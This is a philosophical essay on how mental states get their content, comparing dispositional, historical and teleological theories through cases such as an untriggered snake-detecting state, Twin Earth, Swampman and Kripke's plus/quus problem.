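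This version of the theory has a much worse result for M, which isn't about snakes because no snake has activated it. If a garden hose activates it tomorrow at dusk, Roberta will jump, but she won't have mistaken the hose for a snake, since M will still have no content. Pitt points out that this version also conflicts with any view on which people are born with contentful states. MERMAID also has no content unless it is made up of concepts of things that exist.

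A footnote in Fodor's 1990 essay suggests a weaker requirement, that only things a person really could come across count toward content. If the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, WATER is about H2O alone. If it is so close that the person has missed it only by accident, WATER is about both. This would help Roberta, provided a snake could easily reach her island.

Aydede tests the suggestion on two communities in different parts of a forest on Earth. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ, and neither has the chemistry to tell them apart. Suppose a mountain pass connects them, but a taboo stops anyone from using it. Could one community really come across the other's liquid? What if they couldn't cross today but their descendants could in twenty generations, or if aliens might carry them across? Aydede doubts that any rule could settle such cases without being arbitrary. He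 also notes that if nobody really could come across a unicorn, Fodor would need a different account of UNICORN. M has a similar problem, since whether it was about snakes might depend on how often ships stopped at the island.

By 1994, in *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor had gone back to dispositions alone and argued that twin cases did not threaten the theory. He denied that the laws of nature allow anything like XYZ, presumably because a liquid with a different chemistry would not behave just like water. If only possibilities those laws allow count, WATER is about H2O. But if the laws of biology rule out a woman with a fish's tail, the same restriction takes away the content of MERMAID, and the dispositional account was attractive because it gave MERMAID that content.

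Fodor accepted that some twin cases occur. For example, people used "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing that they differed. He called such cases accidents and said that psychology loses nothing important by ignoring what the twins have in common. This might be reasonable advice for psychologists, but it doesn't explain what makes one person's concept in Aydede's forest about H2O and the other's about XYZ, which needs explaining however rare such pairs are.

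When Aydede raised this with him, Fodor replied that the theory needs only local laws, and that he didn't have to say which possibilities are relevant to them. Aydede illustrates this with Dretske's example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria down towards magnetic north, and so away from the surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. If one considers only northern waters, the magnets reliably point towards oxygen-free water. But south of the equator the same magnets would send the bacteria up to the surface, so if one considers the whole planet, the magnets track only magnetic north. Aydede thinks the choice between these depends on what one wants to explain.

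If the relevant region is Roberta's island, which contains no snakes, it is doubtful that any local law connects snakes with M. If the region is the whole Earth, M is about snakes and Oscar1's WATER is about H2O, as Fodor would want. But none of Roberta's dispositions makes the Earth the right region rather than the island.

Aydede proposes accepting the fifth step and rejecting the sixth. On one useful notion of content, the one that helps predict what the twins will do, they share the content "H2O or XYZ" until they learn what their liquids are made of. On a second notion, restricted to local conditions and useful for other purposes, their contents can differ. Brook and Stainton (1997) offer some support for the first notion in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, where they complain that Fodor underplays how natural it is to think that people's contents stay with them whatever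 their surroundings.

The proposal lets M be about snakes, but it has an odd consequence for the history of science. If learning chemistry changed the content of WATER, then the people who discovered that water is H2O were not studying exactly what their grandparents had thought about. On Putnam's view, the grandparents were thinking about the same liquid but knew less about it.

### Learning periods and first causes

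Other philosophers built history into their theories from the start. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske relied on a learning period. Suppose a girl's parents teach her the concept DOG by showing her only dogs and correcting her until only dogs activate it. During this period, DOG carries the information that a dog is present, which Dretske defines as the probability of a dog, given the activation, being one in those conditions. The content is fixed when the lessons end, so if a fox activates DOG years later, she has made a mistake.

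The theory yields the usual result for Twin Earth, because Oscar1 learned WATER around H2O and Oscar2 learned it around XYZ. But this requires counting only what actually happened during the lessons, not what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had brought a jug of XYZ to one of Oscar1's lessons, it would have activated WATER and nobody would have corrected him. The girl may likewise have had a perfect record only because no fox came by. If someone objects that a lucky record is not enough and considers what would have happened had a fox appeared, the same reasoning includes XYZ in the content of Oscar1's WATER.

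Dretske later replaced the learning period with functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function when some process recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. In 1986 he thought the recruitment had to involve learning, at least for a state to have determinate content. On that version, M has no determinate content, since Roberta has learned nothing with it.

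In 1988 Dretske dropped learning as a condition on having content but kept it for the kind of content that can explain behaviour. M might then be about snakes before any snake appeared, but its being about snakes would not explain why Roberta jumped back when the first one came. One reason to accept this strange result is that the wiring that made her jump was there from birth, and nothing in her own life had put it there because of what it indicated.

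Jesse Prinz combined a disposition with a piece of history. As Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, explains, Prinz held that a concept C is about Xs if it meets two conditions:

- Other things being equal, Xs activate C in all nearby possible worlds where the person has C.
- An X was the "incipient cause" of C, meaning the thing that caused C to originate.

XYZ may meet the first condition for Oscar1's WATER, but it doesn't meet the second, because it was H2O that gave him the concept.

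Artiga objects that Prinz gives a concept's first cause too large a role in fixing its content. Suppose a man forms a concept when he sees a caiman, and for the rest of his life applies it only to crocodiles. On Prinz's account the concept seems to be about caimans, so the man has been wrong about every crocodile he has seen. Prinz could reply that the man later acquired a new concept, whose first cause was a crocodile. But if each new kind of animal starts a new concept, the man can never make a mistake. If it takes many crocodiles to start one, there must be a particular crocodile at which his errors suddenly stop. Artiga thinks it is more plausible that the content shifts gradually, which a theory based on the first cause can't allow.

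M may meet the first of Prinz's conditions, but it doesn't meet the second, so it has no content yet. Its eventual content could also depend on luck. If a hose is the first thing to activate M, and we count that as the origin of the concept, then M is about hoses as long as hoses would activate it in all nearby worlds. Otherwise, nothing meets both conditions and M is about nothing. M isn't about snakes in either case, although it is still just as well suited to detecting them.

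However, snakes may have helped to bring M about before Roberta was born. Her ancestors may have lived among snakes for a very long time before they reached the island, and those whose brains contained something like M may have survived more often.

### Functions inherited from ancestors

Teleological theories base content on actual causal history by appealing to biological functions, which most of their defenders explain through natural selection. On this view, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function.

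An individual organ can have a function it has never performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland whose function is to secrete melatonin even though it is too damaged to do so. A baby's lungs have the function of breathing before she has taken a breath. So M could have a function connected with snakes even if it has never been active, as long as the corresponding states in Roberta's ancestors were active and helped them survive.

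Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about which part of that past fixes content. Millikan looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of them insects. Its visual state guides the system that catches prey, and in the past that system fed frogs only when there was food where they snapped. So on her view, the state is about frog food. In Roberta's case, the relevant system is the one that would make her jump back. Jumping back helped her ancestors when a snake was in front of them, or perhaps only when the snake was dangerous.

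Neander looks at what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. She concludes that the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, M would be about things with a certain visible shape, because Roberta's ancestors couldn't see venom. If a coiled hose has that shape, M would represent the hose accurately.

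Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan concerns creatures that have never met the thing their state is supposed to be about. His imaginary kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a state that red things activate. They enjoy being in it, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection spreads the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state is about there being fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory, it is about red. Pietroski finds Millikan's result absurd, since a kimu today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one, and would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

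Unlike M, the kimu's state is active every morning. But the objection still challenges the idea that M's content comes entirely from its usefulness to Roberta's ancestors. M has an advantage over the kimu's state, because a snake would activate M, while a snorf would not activate the kimu's state. In M's case, the disposition and the inherited function pick out roughly the same thing.

M can inherit a function only if selection shaped it. If M appeared in Roberta through a new mutation, it would have no function, even if its wiring were the same. On a teleological theory, it would then have no content, though her great-grandchildren's copies might have some if there were snakes around by then.

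A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. To allow for this, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that recent selection determines a trait's function. If Roberta's people have lived without snakes for a few generations, M probably still has its function. After a hundred thousand years, M might have lost it, as emus' wings have lost the function of flight. On this version, two women with identical brains, neither of whom has ever met a snake, could differ in whether they have a state about snakes, because their families left the mainland at different times.

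Many concepts are too recent for natural selection to have produced them, and Millikan accounts for these with functions that derive from other functions. When an octopus settles on an unusual patch of seabed, its skin may form a pattern that no octopus has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, because selection favoured the mechanism that produces such patterns. Millikan thinks that mechanisms for recognising kinds of animals can likewise give a new concept the function of recognising a particular species. The octopus has a seabed to match, however, and if M is a concept of this sort, Roberta has encountered no snakes on her island to match it to.

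Twin Earth is no problem for Millikan's theory, because Oscar1's ancestors survived by drinking H2O and Oscar2's by drinking XYZ. It is less clear that Neander's theory separates the twins' perceptual states, because the two liquids look and taste the same. MERMAID is difficult for both theories, since no mermaid ever contributed to anyone's survival. One common answer is that teleology explains only the simplest representations, from which people build the others. Another is that a theory of reference may not need to specify what MERMAID would apply to in other possible worlds, because it applies to nothing in the actual world.

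### Swampman

In the Twin Earth case, two people have the same dispositions but different histories. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined someone with normal dispositions and no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and appears to go on writing his philosophy, and nobody notices the change. But Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He said it couldn't recognise his friends because it "never cognized anything in the first place".

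When Swampman forms, nothing has ever activated any of his states, and the same is true of M. If M lacks content because it has no history, so does his entire mind.

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. If a truck came towards him, he would leap out of its way, and it seems natural to say that he saw it coming. Fodor argued in 1994 that Swampman thinks much of what Davidson thought, such as that it is Wednesday and that water is wet, because the two have the same dispositions. Fodor counted this in favour of his theory, although his own 1990 requirement of an actual cause would have ruled it out. Artiga points out that Prinz has the same difficulty. Prinz chose a condition about nearby possible worlds so that Swampman could have concepts, but then added a second condition that rules this out.

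Even those who believe that Swampman thinks should not attribute all of Davidson's thoughts to him. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, since he wasn't there, and he is mistaken if he believes that Davidson's house is his. If Putnam is right, Swampman's concept WATER may not be about H2O specifically. The disagreement is over whether any of his states can be true or false.

One argument that content needs an actual causal history relies on norms. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) illustrates it with a man who is having a heart attack. Something is wrong with him, because his heart is supposed to pump blood. Now suppose an exact replica of him forms by accident, clutching its chest. Nothing in the replica is supposed to do anything, so nothing in it has gone wrong. Dretske made the same point about a random replica of his old car, whose "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the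 fuel in its "tank". The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Millikan and others extend this to the thoughts of Swampman, an accidental replica of a person. If no part of Swampman's brain is supposed to represent the world correctly, none of it can represent the world incorrectly, and so none of it represents the world at all.

This shows that Swampman has no biological functions, at least if functions come from selection. But the asymmetric dependence theory doesn't explain error through functions. On that theory, Swampman makes a mistake if a hose at dusk makes him think of a snake, since hoses can trigger that thought in him only because snakes can. The argument from norms therefore also needs the premise that no such account of error succeeds. The problems with Fodor's theory give some support to that premise, but they don't depend on Swampman.

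Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that only history can limit what thoughts refer to. Swampman's actual future can't determine what he thinks about, because he may never come across some of the things he seems to think about and may misidentify others. The theorist therefore has to add situations that never happen, and Millikan finds no principled way to choose them. If we may imagine Davidson's wife standing in front of Swampman, it is unclear whether we may also imagine her in a disguise designed to fool him, or imagine her double instead. It is equally unclear whether we may plant fruit from another planet that looks exactly like apples, or give him glasses, an electron microscope or equipment for producing illusions. We can't restrict the choice to normal conditions, because Swampman has no species or past to determine which conditions are normal for him.

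Her argument applies directly to Roberta. To work out what M is about, a dispositional theorist imagines a snake on the island. We could as easily imagine a shipload of legless lizards that look just like snakes to Roberta. Unlike Swampman, Roberta has a species and a past, so it makes sense to ask what is normal for her, but her island normally has no snakes.

Millikan's challenge resembles Aydede's question about what people in the forest really could come across, but Aydede responds by letting the content include everything the thinker can't tell apart, while Millikan abandons dispositions. A dispositional theorist might reply that Millikan asks for too much, since salt is soluble even though nobody can list every situation in which it would fail to dissolve. But "soluble" can have vague boundaries without causing trouble, whereas someone who says that M is about snakes, rather than about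 snakes-or-legless-lizards, needs a reason for drawing the line exactly there.

Other defenders of the view that content requires a causal history reply that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. They compare thought to water: XYZ seems to be water but isn't, because it lacks the hidden nature that water turned out to have. Having a certain history may be the hidden nature of thought, in which case Swampman would only seem to think. They think we should choose between theories by how well they explain the thoughts of actual people and animals.

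The comparison is reasonable, but it also weakens the case against dispositional accounts, which began with a judgement about an imaginary planet. If a good theory can justify rejecting the judgement that Swampman thinks, a good theory could also justify rejecting the judgement that Oscar1's WATER excludes XYZ. Aydede notes that philosophers have generally taken a theory to be refuted if it gives the twins disjunctive content, yet have routinely denied that Swampman has thoughts despite strong intuitions that he does. Someone who treats the cases differently needs to explain why, and can't simply say that history matters to content, since the cases were supposed to help decide whether it does.

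Consciousness makes Swampman harder to dismiss. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at any moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman has the same sensation of red that Davidson would have had. It then presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this looks like a state with content. Dretske responded by making experience depend on content too, so that Swampman experiences nothing, which is consistent but makes the theory harder to believe.

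Lalor looks for a position between the two sides. He imagines that just after Swampman forms, a fly buzzes round him, and he follows it with his eyes and tries to brush it away. Lalor claims that by then some of Swampman's states are about the fly, but that he had no thoughts before, because nothing tied him to one environment rather than another. On this view, Swampman would still have no thoughts if he were moved from planet to planet, each with its own fly-like insects, too fast to complete a single perception. Millikan and Neander hold the stricter view that without an evolutionary past Swampman could not even learn, and could only behave as if he were learning.

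Lalor prefers a cautious version of this idea, but he also considers a generous one, on which a single contact is enough to tie a creature to an environment, and all its other states get their content in relation to that environment. Roberta has been in contact with the Earth all her life, so M could be about the Earth's snakes before she met one, and not about the snake-like animals of some other planet. But this raises the question about local laws again, because we still have to say whether her environment is the Earth or only the island.

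### What each account implies

The table applies the four kinds of account to the same four cases.

| Account | WATER in the two Oscars | Swampman when he forms | MERMAID | Roberta's M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely dispositional | "H2O or XYZ" in both | Has thoughts | About mermaids, if the laws of nature allow them | About snakes |
| Historical (Dretske's learning period) | H2O in Oscar1, XYZ in Oscar2 | No thoughts | No content, unless it is made up of other concepts | No content yet |
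| Mixed (Fodor in 1990, Prinz) | H2O in Oscar1, XYZ in Oscar2 | No thoughts | No content, unless it is made up of other concepts | No content yet |
| Teleological (Millikan, Neander) | H2O in Oscar1, XYZ in Oscar2, at least for Millikan | No thoughts | No content of its own, unless it is made up of other concepts | About snakes or their visible shape, if selection shaped M and its function has not lapsed |

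The mixed accounts give the same verdicts as the historical one because they require an actual cause as well as a disposition, so a state without that cause lacks content whatever its dispositions. The two Oscars have the same dispositions, so any difference in content between their concepts has to come from their pasts or their surroundings. The simplest way to get that difference is to require that the thinker's own concept has already been activated by the thing it is about. But that requirement also removes the content of every state that has never been triggered, including M. To keep M's content and still distinguish the Oscars' concepts, a dispositional theorist has to use something other than M's own past, such as the lives of Roberta's ancestors or the region of the world she belongs to, and then say how recent those ancestors must be or how large the region is.

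## Whether dispositions pick out one content

Even a complete list of the situations in which M would become active, covering every snake, hose and legless lizard that could come near Roberta, might not settle what M is about. A state has determinate content if there is a fact about which of several candidate contents it has, and there are three main reasons to doubt that dispositions could provide this fact. The first is distance, since a snake activates M through the light it reflects and the pattern on Roberta's retina, and M might be about either of these instead. The second is overlap, since wherever there is a snake there is also a vertebrate and a collection of snake parts. The third comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which presents an argument that a person's dispositions are too limited and too full of mistakes to determine what she means.

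### Distance

The same problem arises for hearing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dog's bark moves the eardrum and then the stapes, a small bone in the ear, before anything in the brain represents a dog. The resulting thought seems to be about the dog, although the movement of the stapes is a nearer cause and occurs every time. Asymmetric dependence tends to pick out the nearer cause as the content, at least for a state like M that has only one causal route to the world.

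If M is about whatever would make its activation most likely, it is about the pattern a snake casts on Roberta's retina, not the snake. Suppose a snake in view has an 80% chance of casting the right pattern, and the pattern has a 90% chance of activating M. If snakes have no other way of activating M, a snake has a 72% chance of activating it, which is lower than the pattern's 90%.

One could reverse this and say that M is about whatever its activation makes most likely. But if snakes caused 70 of every 100 activations and hoses caused 25, "snake or hose" would be more likely than "snake", at 95% to 70%. This version is especially bad for M, because on an island without snakes something else would cause every activation. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solve the disjunction problem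 and some solve the distance problem, but none solves both.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories get distance wrong because they rely on information alone, and suggest adding functions. Millikan's kind of function seems to help. Jumping back from a snake may have saved Roberta's ancestors, but jumping back from a pattern on one's own retina never saved anyone. Functions of the visual system help less, because the system responds to snakes by responding to retinal patterns. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) argues that even Neander's theory, which relies on functions of this kind, faces the distance problem.

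Schulte's solution relies on perceptual constancy. A snake two metres away casts an image on the retina about twice as wide as it would from four metres, but it doesn't look twice as big, because the visual system corrects for distance. Similar mechanisms correct for lighting and angle. Many different patterns on the retina can therefore lead to the same perceptual state, and the thing they have in common is outside the eye. Schulte holds that a perceptual state is about something outside the eye only if a constancy mechanism produces the state, and he adds two other conditions.

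This would suit a state that has never been active, because what M would respond to across all these changes is already a fact about Roberta. Her visual system has corrected for distance all her life when she looks at ropes and branches, and it would do the same for her first snake.

*Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, a reply to Schulte, objects that the core of his solution is a restricted version of Dretske's 1986 solution, and that he doesn't argue for the restriction. Dretske suggested that a creature might detect the same thing by several routes, with only the thing itself common to all of them. The state might instead be about a list of the routes. Dretske replied, much as Fodor did about COW, that the list would have no end, because a creature that can learn could always add another route. Schulte deals with a disjunction problem by adding a "naturalness" condition, which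 the reply calls ad hoc.

The complaint is fair if the condition's only purpose is to exclude lists of retinal patterns. But anyone who thinks COW is about cows, rather than some long list that happens to include them, needs a reason to prefer simple contents. A general preference for natural properties would be less ad hoc than one that applied only to vision.

Causes that come before the snake are easier to exclude from M's content. Every snake that might activate M has parents, but M isn't about the parents. A snake assembled from scratch in a laboratory would also activate M, and a snake's parents would not activate M merely by having offspring that stayed out of sight.

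### Overlap

Even if M is about something out in the grass, it could be about any of several things there. We can test two candidates counterfactually by considering a possible situation in which only one of them is present and determining whether M would become active.

| Candidate content for M | Situation that separates it from "snake" | Would M become active? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate | A dog in view | No | M is not about vertebrates |
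| Scaly, legless animal from overseas | A snake that hatched on the island | Yes | M is not restricted to animals from overseas |
| Thing with a snake's shape | A rubber snake | Yes | The test favours the shape over the snake |
| Undetached snake parts | None is possible | – | The test gives no result |

The test rules out "vertebrate" as the content of M because most vertebrates would leave M inactive, even though all snakes are vertebrates. It also rules out candidates that only happen to apply to the same things. Every scaly, legless animal that Roberta could meet today might come from overseas, but that could change without any change in M.

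For the rubber snake, the test distinguishes between the candidates but seems to give the wrong one. Ken Aizawa offers a similar example in the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Colour vision may have evolved in primates because it helped them find fruit. Yet their visual states might represent only red, roundish things, since eating these is worthwhile as long as enough of them are fruit. Asymmetric dependence has the same problem with rubber snakes as with hoses, since the resemblance is symmetric.

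Undetached parts are a harder problem, which goes back to W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, but it might also mean undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Nobody can point at one of these without pointing at the others. Frances Egan, another commenter on Piccinini's post, makes the same point about the relations that causal theorists use to explain content. If such a relation holds between a mental state and cows, it also holds between that state and undetached cow parts.

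No counterfactual test can settle whether Roberta's mental state is about snakes or undetached snake parts, because there is no possible situation in which she sees one without the other. Asymmetric dependence can't settle it either, because the law linking snakes to that state and the law linking undetached snake parts to it couldn't hold without each other.

One response appeals to what would happen after M became active. Eric Thomson suggests in the same discussion that the visual system may use separate markers to keep track of individual objects. It would use two markers if two pieces of something moved apart, and one if they came together. So if a single snake in the grass would make Roberta count one thing, M is presumably about the snake and not its many parts. This helps because Roberta can have such dispositions before she has seen a snake. But Quine had already considered counting.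 Someone who reinterprets "gavagai" as undetached rabbit part can also reinterpret the word for "one", so that the stranger counts groups of parts that belong to the same rabbit. Thomson's markers could be reinterpreted in the same way.

Dan Ryder, who favours a teleological theory, answers Egan by appealing to causal explanation. Physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Similarly, Ryder thinks the best explanation of why evolution favoured a tracking system will mention objects rather than their undetached parts. He admits this assumes that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, but argues that anyone who denies that assumption will end up denying that thoughts have anything objective to be about.

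A dispositional theorist can borrow this answer without appealing to evolution, by saying that M is about whatever would figure in the most natural explanation of its activation. Daniel Weiskopf objects in the same discussion that such assumptions about properties are very strong, and arguably not naturalistic. They also change the theory, because if natural divisions are needed to settle whether M is about a snake or its parts, Roberta's dispositions alone do not determine M's content.

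Names raise a related problem. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and decides that "London" is not pretty, without realising that they are the same city. It seems Fodor must assign the same content to both concepts, whatever London would activate through one of them. Fodor accepts this and says that only the vehicles differ, as if Pierre had two words in his head.

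Bilgrami replies that a person can make Pierre's mistake with a single name. Someone might believe that there were two men called Paderewski, one a pianist and the other a statesman. One could say that this person has two vehicles, PADEREWSKI1 and PADEREWSKI2, but Bilgrami thinks the only reason to say so is how this person draws inferences. If that is right, how someone would reason with a concept matters as well as what would activate it. For some concepts, these dispositions to reason may also exist before the concept is first used.

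### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presents an argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. The argument does not rely on chains of causes or overlapping objects. Kripke uses arithmetic as his example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the argument threatens thoughts as well as words because it depends on the difference between correct and incorrect uses, which applies to anything with content.

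Suppose Saul has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57 and he answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that until now he has used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

Plus and quus both give 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55, but for 68 and 57 plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If Saul meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word in the same way, he should say 5. Kripke admits that this is a crazy suggestion, but some fact about Saul should make it false. His past answers fit both functions equally well. Even if he once told himself to add by counting out two heaps together, the sceptic can ask what he meant by "counting". If the sceptic is right that no fact about Saul's past settles what he meant, no fact settles what he means now.

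Dispositions seem to be the missing fact. Nobody had asked Saul for 68 + 57 before, but he would have answered 125 if they had. M gets its content from dispositions in the same way before Roberta sees a snake. Kripke has three objections to this use of dispositions.

First, Saul's dispositions are finite. Writing out a number with ten billion digits, at one digit a second, would take more than three hundred years. He isn't disposed to add numbers like that, because he would die first. The sceptic can then redefine quus to give the same answer as plus for every pair of numbers Saul could add, and 5 for all the rest, so that nothing he would ever say distinguishes the two.

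Second, Saul is disposed to make mistakes. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of someone who answers 456 when asked for 189 + 277. The right answer is 466, but he forgot to carry a one. If he means whatever function fits his answers, then he means one that gives 456 for these numbers, and he hasn't made a mistake.

Third, dispositions concern what Saul would say, whereas meaning concerns what he should say. Kripke writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". Many philosophers deny that meaning alone obliges Saul to say 125, but they usually accept that if he means plus, then 125 is correct and 5 is not. A dispositional account has to explain at least this difference in correctness.

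The objection about mistakes is the disjunction problem again, and it applies to M too. The objection about finite dispositions applies less well. A "snose" is anything that is either a snake within a million light years of Earth or a garden hose beyond that distance. Roberta can't travel that far, so every snose she could meet is a snake. But if she and a hose were out there in good light, M would presumably stay inactive, and this case requires no change in Roberta except her location.

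### Bigger brains and normal conditions

Simon Blackburn defended dispositions in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that a fragile glass could break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Perhaps Saul's disposition to add also extends to numbers he will never reach.

Boghossian replied in 2015 that the two cases differ. The glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri as it is on Earth, but Saul might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain he might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not give him the potential to be world champion now. Kripke also objected that we are confident Saul's enlarged brain would give the sum only because we assume he would still mean plus.

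Jared Warren's defence of dispositionalism (2020) does not require imagining anyone with a larger brain. According to Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), Warren starts with sums that people do in steps. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for the Wittgenstein of Kripke's book.) Someone asked for 1,091 + 2,906 adds 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on until she reaches 3,997. With much longer numbers, she would die before finishing, but she is still disposed to add the two digits in each column and anything carried. Warren counts these linked dispositions as one composite disposition to give the sum. This is more plausible than Blackburn's proposal, because the ten-billionth column is no harder to add than the first, and Saul already has the relevant skill.

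Warren deals with mistakes by counting only some of Saul's dispositions. Saul means plus if his disposition to give the sum is:

- general, so that he gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of the relevant situations;
- stable, so that the proportion of other answers approaches zero as he keeps rechecking; and
- normal, in that it concerns situations where nothing interferes with his general cognitive functioning, such as drink or exhaustion.

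On this account, 456 is a mistake because Saul would eventually settle on 466 if he kept checking his work while sober and rested.

Berg's *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025) argues that the stability condition does not rule out the sceptic's alternative to plus. Suppose Saul tries 68 + 57 over and over, and let "temporal quus" mean quus on prime-numbered attempts and plus on all the others. If Saul says 125 every time, his answer is wrong for temporal quus on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes become rarer, making up 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000, and fewer than 8% of the first million. The proportion of answers that don't fit temporal quus therefore approaches zero too, so stability does not favour plus. One could require that no errors remain, but real people do not meet that standard.

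Berg also asks what counts as interference. Saul would answer differently without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't interfere with his thinking. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which included oxygen. This may be a good answer, but it relies on history, so a dispositional theorist who wants Swampman to have thoughts can't use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection. Suppose Saul meets all of Warren's conditions and gives the sum. He might mean plus and be right, or mean some other function and be wrong. It is hard to see how a description of normal conditions could rule out every other function without mentioning what Saul means. Warren could answer that, on his account, meaning plus just is having these dispositions, so there is no further possibility to rule out. But that answer helps only if we have a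 reason to accept the account.

### Masks and finks

C. B. Martin and John Heil defended the dispositional account in 1998 by rejecting an assumption behind Kripke's objections, that Saul is disposed to give a certain answer if and only if he would give it when asked. Martin's example of a dead wire that becomes live when a conductor touches it shows that something can respond as if it had a disposition it lacks. There are also two ways that something can have a disposition but fail to respond accordingly.

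A fink removes a disposition before it can take effect. In David Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will instantly cast a spell to toughen it if anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if someone struck it. A mask, also called an antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference with a fire that could burn down a house if it got too hot. Sprinklers that put out the fire are a fink, whereas steel plates that drop down around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire stays just as hot.

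Suppose the connection between Roberta's eyes and her mental state M is so delicate that the sight of a snake would burn it out just before the signal reached M. The snake would then remove M's disposition to be activated before it could take effect. Or suppose the sight of a snake would cause such panic that other brain activity suppressed M but left the connection intact. In both cases, a snake would not activate M. But the connection exists now, just as it would without the risk of burn-out or panic. So M may still be about snakes if its content depends on the disposition, but it is not about them if its content depends on what would actually happen.

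Martin and Heil treat Saul's limits similarly. He has a disposition to give the sum of any two numbers, but tiredness, forgetfulness and death interfere with it. When a loud noise makes him forget to carry, for example, he is still disposed to give the correct answer, 466, but the noise masks that disposition. On their view, Kripke was wrong to infer from Saul's failures that he lacked the disposition.

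Handfield and Bird accept the point about noise but argue that most of Saul's failures have causes inside him. Suppose the sorcerer had built his spell into the glass, so that any blow would make the glass change its own structure. It is natural to say that this glass isn't fragile. They make the same point about masks by comparing two men, Joon and Jim. Joon is lactose intolerant and sometimes masks his intolerance by adding the enzyme lactase to his drinks. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he has a permanently masked intolerance. If Saul's own memory makes it impossible for him to add twenty-digit numbers in his head, he seems not to be disposed to do so.

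Temporary states may be an exception. Michael Fara suggested that someone who gets stomach-aches from lemons still has this disposition after drinking milk, even if the milk would prevent a stomach-ache for an hour. Similarly, Saul might still be disposed to add correctly while he is drunk. But the limits on Saul's memory and lifespan are permanent, so this exception would not cover them.

If we allow permanent masks anyway, Saul can be disposed to answer 466 and also, because of his bad memory, disposed to answer 456. If having a disposition to follow a rule were enough for following it, he would be following two conflicting rules. Handfield and Bird call the task of choosing between them the privileging problem.

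We could try to choose by looking for the part of Saul that does the adding. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't show larger sums, but the fault seems to lie in its display and memory rather than its processor. Handfield and Bird reply that Saul's "processor" is also made of brain tissue that will decay, and that a processor without any memory may not do anything that looks like adding long numbers. We would also still have to explain why the processor alone, rather than the processor and memory together, determines what Saul means.

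M fits this proposal better than addition does, because M is part of Roberta. If she has had cataracts since birth, no snake would activate M. The cataracts are inside her but outside M and its connections in the brain, so one could say that they mask M's disposition without removing it. This requires a reason to draw the boundary around M and its connections while leaving out the eyes. Saying that this is the part that represents snakes would assume what the disposition was supposed to explain.

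### Why these dispositions?

Guardo thinks that dispositional accounts would face a problem even if they assigned the right meaning to every word. Suppose Warren is right that Saul's general, stable and normal dispositions fit plus. Saul also has dispositions to give other answers when he is drunk or tired, and Guardo asks why the first set determines what he means. He calls this the Privilege Argument. Handfield and Bird's problem is different because it involves a disposition and something that would block it, whereas Guardo's examples are dispositions to give different answers to the same question in different conditions.

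It would be circular to say that the first set matters because it produces right answers, since the theory is meant to explain correctness.

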